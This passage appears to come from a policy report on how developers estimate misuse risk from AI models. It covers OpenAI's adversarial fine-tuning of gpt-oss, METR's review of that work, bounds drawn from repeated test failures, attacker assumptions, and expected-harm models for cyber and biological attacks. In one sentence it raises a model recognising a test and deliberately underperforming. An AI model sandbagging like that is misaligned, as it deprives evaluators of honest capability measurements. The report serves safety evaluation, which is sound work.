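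Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could do substantial extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. On the five-level scale that Halstead and Righetti adapted from RAND, a budget of $1–10 million belongs at level 4, alongside Iran and North Korea, although Wallace and colleagues don't say how many people the attacker has.

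A lack of expertise would probably limit an attacker building a model from scratch more than a lack of computing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model required 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which the assumed attacker could afford.

OpenAI's researchers played the role of the attacker and trained the model further to maximise its capability in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in the company's framework, because the model was far from the High level there and they didn't expect extra training to change that.

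| Field | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on average on four external tests | Generally the best, but on most tests another model came close |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so if the strongest version of gpt-oss was no more capable, it should be below High too. But o3 was close to the High threshold in biology, where it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests. OpenAI had also treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks earlier.

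The other open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues didn't give these models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little.

The conclusion also depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if it had been released earlier. OpenAI began by comparing it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the other two models came out partway through the study. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had time to compare gpt-oss only with the DeepSeek model, and found that gpt-oss with extra training scored about three to five points higher on average.

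OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the specially trained versions didn't reach High capability in either field. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They thought the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available. Since small gains add up over successive releases, they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

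### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR (2025) describes the task as deliberately narrow. Reviewers could suggest better elicitation or additional tests, but only those OpenAI could implement within 14 working days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

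METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI:

- corrected a biology test that had overstated performance, and reran all the models on it;
- extended the extra training to cover more of the skill that this test measures;
- showed how scores changed with more computing power at the time of the test;
- stated its assumptions about the attacker's money, expertise and data;
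- separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.

METR counts these five as done but considers the sixth, to publish clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it used the corrected test but described its overall decision as "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. So outsiders can check much of how OpenAI measured the model's ability, but not how far the result was from those thresholds.

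The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to apply stronger supporting software across all the tests. It had tried this on some and expected little further gain on the rest. That may be right, but an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model can keep trying for much longer than 14 working days.

### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing of a modified model "a crucial step" before an open-weight release. It ranks audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risk.

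Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has also adopted this method in guidance it developed with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Under this framework, developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, not how the model behaves as released. They should also set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models, because more people can modify the model and nobody can monitor those people.

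Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The order matters because Z.AI could still have stopped at either of the first two stages.

Detailed public studies like OpenAI's still appear to be rare. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not said publicly which attackers they have in mind. Researchers also still don't know how to estimate rigorously the worst that a modified model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

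Evaluators are right to test modified versions of models, since attackers don't have to modify the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already adapted many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model completes a dangerous task once, it has the capability. If it fails every time, it may lack the capability or may have been unlucky. If p is its true chance of success per run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is again (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so

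p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures therefore don't rule out a model that succeeds in about 26% of attempts, though that rate isn't necessarily likely. The true rate may be zero, and evaluators may have good reasons to think so, but the ten runs alone don't show it.

OpenAI's model card reports that no model succeeded in any of 30 trials for each of five simulated attacks on small computer networks. For each attack, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

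Evaluators can work out how many failures they need from the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. Suppose they want to show, at 95% confidence, that an attacker who makes k attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once. They need

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28k

runs without a success. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is more than 2,800 runs. At the $85 a run that the UK institute paid to test Claude Opus 4.6 on its simulated company network, this would cost about $240,000. A large developer could afford that for one test, though probably not for every test on every model.

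Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect what an attacker could sustain, which depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on professional capture-the-flag challenges and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be deterred on a live system, where each failure risks detection. The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI normally runs each challenge 16 times, and if the curve was fitted to those runs, it extrapolates to more than twenty times as many attempts as were tested.

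### Why more runs aren't enough

Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't reveal what the model could do with a better method. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in a test of one common type of software error. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed to retry.

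Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what an AI system can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, and evaluators may never think of the kind of attack that would succeed. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. But Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model, not everything it could do. A misuse evaluation therefore needs an upper bound only for a given group of attackers over a given period.

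OpenAI's model card shows how easily upper and lower bounds can be confused. It describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but states that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better software or elicitation could raise them substantially. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI was trying to find the highest score an attacker could reach, and an attacker could at least match any score it obtained. To treat that score as an upper bound, OpenAI also needed evidence that it could not be raised much further.

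Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already had extensive training in general skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that extra cybersecurity training helped little.

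This is better evidence than a count of failures because it explains why the model failed. But it also suggests where an attacker might do better. Software that keeps track of a long plan could make up for poor time management, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which such software improved results. They list their own simpler tools, small training sets, and the chance that an attacker would combine several models as reasons they may have underestimated the model.

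Developers could allow for later improvements by requiring the best test score to fall well below the danger threshold. Stelling and colleagues call for such safety margins. Developers could choose the size of the margin by retesting old models with new tools and seeing how far the scores rise. Readers can't judge whether the margin for gpt-oss in biology was large enough, because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold.

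### A state or a small group

The strongest attacker would be a major state, so a model that couldn't help a state with an attack should be safe from everyone else. But evaluators can't convincingly imitate a state. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, which have far more specialists and money. States' abilities are also classified, so evaluators can't tell how far short they fall.

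Anthropic ran into this difficulty with a closed model. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, the company said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers had to rule out that a model could help any state before releasing it, they might soon be unable to release any capable model.

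A small group is easier to imitate, and most of the biological and chemical scenarios in companies' policies involve people with limited skill or resources. Google DeepMind, for instance, expects in its policy that actors with low to medium resources will gain the most in those fields. For an open-weight model, however, it would be a mistake to test only what such a group could do with its own skills, because the group can also use other people's work. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team could modify a model and publish the result, which ordinary users could then download and run.

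The team that improves the model doesn't need a harmful purpose. In its review of gpt-oss, METR mentions a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions exclude this case. It seems at least as plausible as a criminal group spending millions of dollars on the same work, and the retrained model would be available to far more people.

Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore consider the attacker separately from whoever improves the model. The attacker can be a small group with little skill in AI. When eliciting the model's capabilities, evaluators should assume the resources of the best-funded team that might publish an improved version, including companies and universities. A state that keeps its improved version secret matters mainly for its own attacks, and it may need little help from a model to carry them out.

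That last reason for setting states aside is becoming weaker. Barnett and Thiergart think sophisticated attackers will often find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to invest in a model, unless the model exceeds human ability or can automate attacks at scale. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra suggests that models are at or near that point in cybersecurity. For such a model, a developer could still use its own tests to support a claim about private groups with, say, less than $10 million and a year to work. To support a claim about states, it would need help from government agencies that know what those states can do.

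## Expected harm as the alternative to the worst case

A developer that tests a model by acting as the strongest plausible attacker learns how much the model could help someone, but not how often anyone would use that help to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators who rank attacks by expected harm try to estimate both. They multiply the harm from each attack by its probability, so even a very rare attack, such as Attack C in the earlier example, can rank first if it would do enough harm.

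The method comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Aviation regulators went further and set a numerical limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites that rule as an example of what regulators could do for AI if they had risk estimates.

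### Attempts, success and harm

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E = n × p × h,

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to an AI model is the difference between the result with the model and the result without it:

ΔE = n₁p₁h₁ − n₀p₀h₀.

Analysts calculate this for each kind of attack and add the results.

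Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, the expected harm becomes $800 million, so the model adds $700 million. An uplift trial would detect only the doubled success rate, which alone would add $100 million.

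### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, set out how to fill in these numbers:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method. The paper's examples allow 560 combinations. Analysts drop the unrealistic ones, favour those with historical precedents, and add a few that AI might newly make possible.
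2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each step, and the damage.
3. **Estimate the factors without AI.** Analysts use past incidents and statistics, and an expert reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators of a model's ability.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new model.
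5. **Estimate the factors with AI.** Experts consider a model that can reliably do a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate each factor for attackers who have it. They work alone, discuss their answers, then estimate again.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and it produces a range of results instead of a single number.

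Once experts have done the fifth step, evaluators can look up a new model's benchmark score and read off the risk without consulting the experts again. This works only until models score close to the benchmark's maximum. The cyber application used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the best model it considered solved 55% of them. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%.

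To check the third step, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and his catching the three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

The method still has the problem of judging plausibility from old evidence, because analysts choose the scenarios before they calculate anything. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards attacks that have been common in the past. They think this may be justified for estimates covering the next 12 months, since new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but much weaker for catastrophes, where a single new kind of attack could cause more harm than all the others combined.

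### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from hobbyists sending phishing emails, through ransomware attacks on small and large companies, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert reviewed its estimates of the effect of AI.

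In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected harm. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, so a developer that measured only success rates would have missed much of it.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall may come from how the experts expressed uncertainty. They sometimes replaced a wide range that had a long upper tail with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowers the average even if the most likely value hasn't changed.

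In the small-company scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, and in some cases the human estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated ones did. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

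Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the comparison is still useful because it shows where the two groups disagree. They largely agree on whether an attack would work, so further research should focus on how many people would attempt it and how much damage it would do.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

Righetti applies the same reasoning to a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He combines his estimates of how many people have the skill with their willingness to try, a 20% chance that an attack would cause an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it did. He then supposes that AI gives science graduates the ten-point gain in laboratory success described earlier and helps attackers make satisfactory plans, with no new safeguards in place.

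Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in a year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
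| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

This change raises expected deaths sevenfold but doesn't affect a bound on the worst outcome, because the epidemic kills just as many people with or without AI. On the British risk register's two-year scale, the chance would rise from about 0.3% to about 2%, moving the attack from the 0.2–1% band to the 1–5% band.

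The reviewers had seen Righetti's report, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The calculation also depends on a gain in laboratory skill that no trial has yet found.

His central figures also understate the expected harm because they are medians, the middle results of his simulation. Expected harm is the average, which the worst results pull upwards. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which his published ranges roughly fit, the average is about four times the median, and expected deaths would be around 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it. A developer that relied on the median would give too little weight to rare disasters.

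Murray and colleagues' estimates have a related problem, because their ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average outcome but not how much outcomes vary around it. They think this approach probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

### Worms and the price of cybercrime

Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from destructive worms in two ways. They built a model from attackers' ability, their willingness and the potential damage, and they also asked survey respondents to estimate the total risk directly. Each wave of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents, who compared a world without further progress in AI with one in which a freely downloadable AI model enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits.

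In the model, that ability adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm alone. Respondents' median estimate of the damage from all such worms in 2026 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage roughly tripled.

Using both methods is a sensible check, since a large gap between their results would suggest that the model leaves out something the respondents considered important. The check can't reveal errors that the model and the respondents share, and they may share some because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report. The respondents disagreed most about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

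Anterola and colleagues tried to use expected harm to set a common threshold for all developers. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. This estimate is proportional to their starting figure for global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that figure alone across its interval would move the estimate from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves as illustrations, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders.

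About 73% of the total comes from crimes such as phishing and email fraud by attackers with little skill. Almost none of these crimes would be a catastrophe by itself, so the total isn't comparable with California's threshold of $1 billion from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Under their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards, which doesn't use the total, a model would cross the first level if it could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget.

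### Why biology has no agreed number

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a threshold, and they gave no figure for the number of attempts or the harm. There is no agreed test for the later stages of an attack, where the potential consequences are greatest.

They also warn against multiplying the chances of success at each stage without checking whether an attacker has more than one way through it. A second route helps an attacker just as a second attempt does. Two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of working give a 19% chance that at least one works. An evaluator who tested only one of them would estimate 10%, about half the true value.

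Righetti did produce a number for much the same threat, but numbers serve different purposes in the two papers. His highest estimate of the chance of an epidemic with AI is more than 80 times his lowest. A developer can use a range that wide to judge whether the risk justifies substantial spending, but a regulator could hardly use it to enforce a limit, because a company and its auditor could use the same evidence to defend figures that far apart.

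### The quarrel over terrorism risk

Researchers argued about estimates of this kind long before they applied them to AI. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk, partly because it treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. Critics of the design basis threat make the same objection.

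Ignoring how attackers respond to a safeguard makes it look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt one kind of attack and a safeguard stops 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 switch to another attack that is just as likely to succeed and just as harmful, the safeguard has prevented the equivalent of 20 attempts, not 80.

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that even well-calibrated experts could mislead a defender. Terrorists can research their options before choosing, so they may act on information the defender's experts don't have. With AI, they can also try a model and find out which parts of a plan it is good at.

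Critics also object that writing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. In a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That forecast is hard to score because the result depends on whether the chlorine truck bombs that insurgents used in Iraq count as chemical attacks.

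The cyber study also gives reasons for caution. Murray and colleagues found that when they asked one expert how AI would change a factor, the expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

### What defenders of the numbers reply

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues argued for using probabilistic models of terrorism alongside other methods. The formula allows the number of attempts to vary, so analysts can ask experts how many people would attempt each attack after a safeguard is in place, including those who would switch from something else. But the experts need to know what attackers want, and their answers go out of date. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now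 increasingly only steals them.

Halstead and Righetti address the concern about false precision by publishing wide ranges and asking readers to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude guides. They think explicit estimates are better than intuition alone. The best argument for this view is that a developer can't avoid judging the probability of an attack, because whether or not it adds a safeguard, it acts as if that probability were above or below some level.

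That level is easy to calculate. If a safeguard costs C a year and removes a share r of the chance of an attack that would do harm H, it is worth its cost when the yearly probability is above

C / (r × H).

A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 1% a year. Two experts who estimate that chance at 2% and 10% should therefore make the same decision, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five. If their estimates were 0.1% and 5%, they would reach different decisions, and they would know that they had to resolve their disagreement about the probability of an attack.

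This answers the complaint about precision fairly well for decisions about spending, but it is a poor defence of very detailed models, which require more guesses. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten factors form 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent. The terrorism researchers whose work Righetti reviews recommend keeping models simple, consulting a representative range of experts and discussing the threat in words as well as numbers.

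### Screening by worst case and ranking by expected harm

Neither method chooses tests well by itself, as the following invented figures show.

| Attack | Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks a year without the model | With the model | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| X | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Y | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 50 |
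| Z | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 10 |

Evaluators would choose Z if they looked only for the worst outcome, and W if they looked only at expected harm. With the second approach, a programme meant to prevent catastrophes would spend its time on frequent small attacks, much as phishing dominates the total that Anterola and colleagues calculated.

The methods work better in sequence. Evaluators first use the bounding argument to set aside attacks that can't reach the threshold for a catastrophe, which removes W if the threshold is 1,000 deaths. They then rank the remaining attacks by the expected harm the model would add, which puts Y first.

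Z ranks below Y, but their ranges overlap so much that evaluators have good reason to test both attacks. Z's probability is the hardest to estimate, and if the true figures were ten times higher, Z would add 100 deaths a year and move above Y.

Before testing, evaluators can assume the model gives the greatest help they think it could, and use the ranking to decide what to test first. They can then replace their assumptions with the test results. They can also see which uncertain factor affects the total most. Murray and colleagues recommend concentrating further evaluation on that factor, since a test can change a decision only if its result was in doubt.

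Some outcomes may be too bad to trade off against other considerations. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to require firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and to use probabilities for everything else. For misuse, the nearest thing to a guarantee is evidence that the strongest plausible attacker couldn't get the necessary help from the model. Someone still has to decide which events are categorically unacceptable, and if the list grows too long, developers can no longer make trade-offs.

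### What a safeguard is worth

Once tests have failed to show that an AI model is harmless, the developer needs to know how much a safeguard would reduce the harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to estimate this, developed with Redwood Research and others. Testers measure how much effort it takes to misuse the AI model despite its safeguards. The developer enters the results in a risk model, along with the results of its dangerous capability tests and its assumptions about attackers. The risk model estimates how far the extra effort would slow attackers down or make them give up. In the formula for expected harm, safeguards therefore lower both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

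The estimate of expected harm needs updating after the model is released, because attackers learn and more of them try. AISI suggests continuous testing or rewards for people who report weaknesses, so that the developer can respond if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

Anterola and colleagues instead work backwards from a limit of $1 billion a year in added cyber harm. They calculate that to stay below it, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. They present this as a target for auditors to check, not as something any company has achieved.

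Righetti's estimates can give a rough value for a biological safeguard. He equates 12,000 additional expected deaths with about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death. At the low ends of his ranges, AI adds about 1,050 deaths a year, worth around $9 billion. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model gives this much help. A safeguard that prevented half of the added harm would then be worth about $450 million a year at the low end and $5 billion at his central estimate. The developer would weigh this value against the cost of running the safeguard and the burden on legitimate biologists whose questions the model refuses.

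The share of harm that a safeguard prevents depends on who the attackers are. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected safeguards on a closed model to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, while sophisticated ones could probably get around them. The median respondent also expected some benefit from giving trusted defenders the model four months before an open-weight release, though several doubted that four months would be enough. A developer should therefore estimate the reduction in harm separately for each group of attackers. Refusals and monitoring could prevent much of the added harm if most of it comes from graduates working alone, as in Righetti's model. They would prevent far less if most of it comes from states, but would burden legitimate users just as much.
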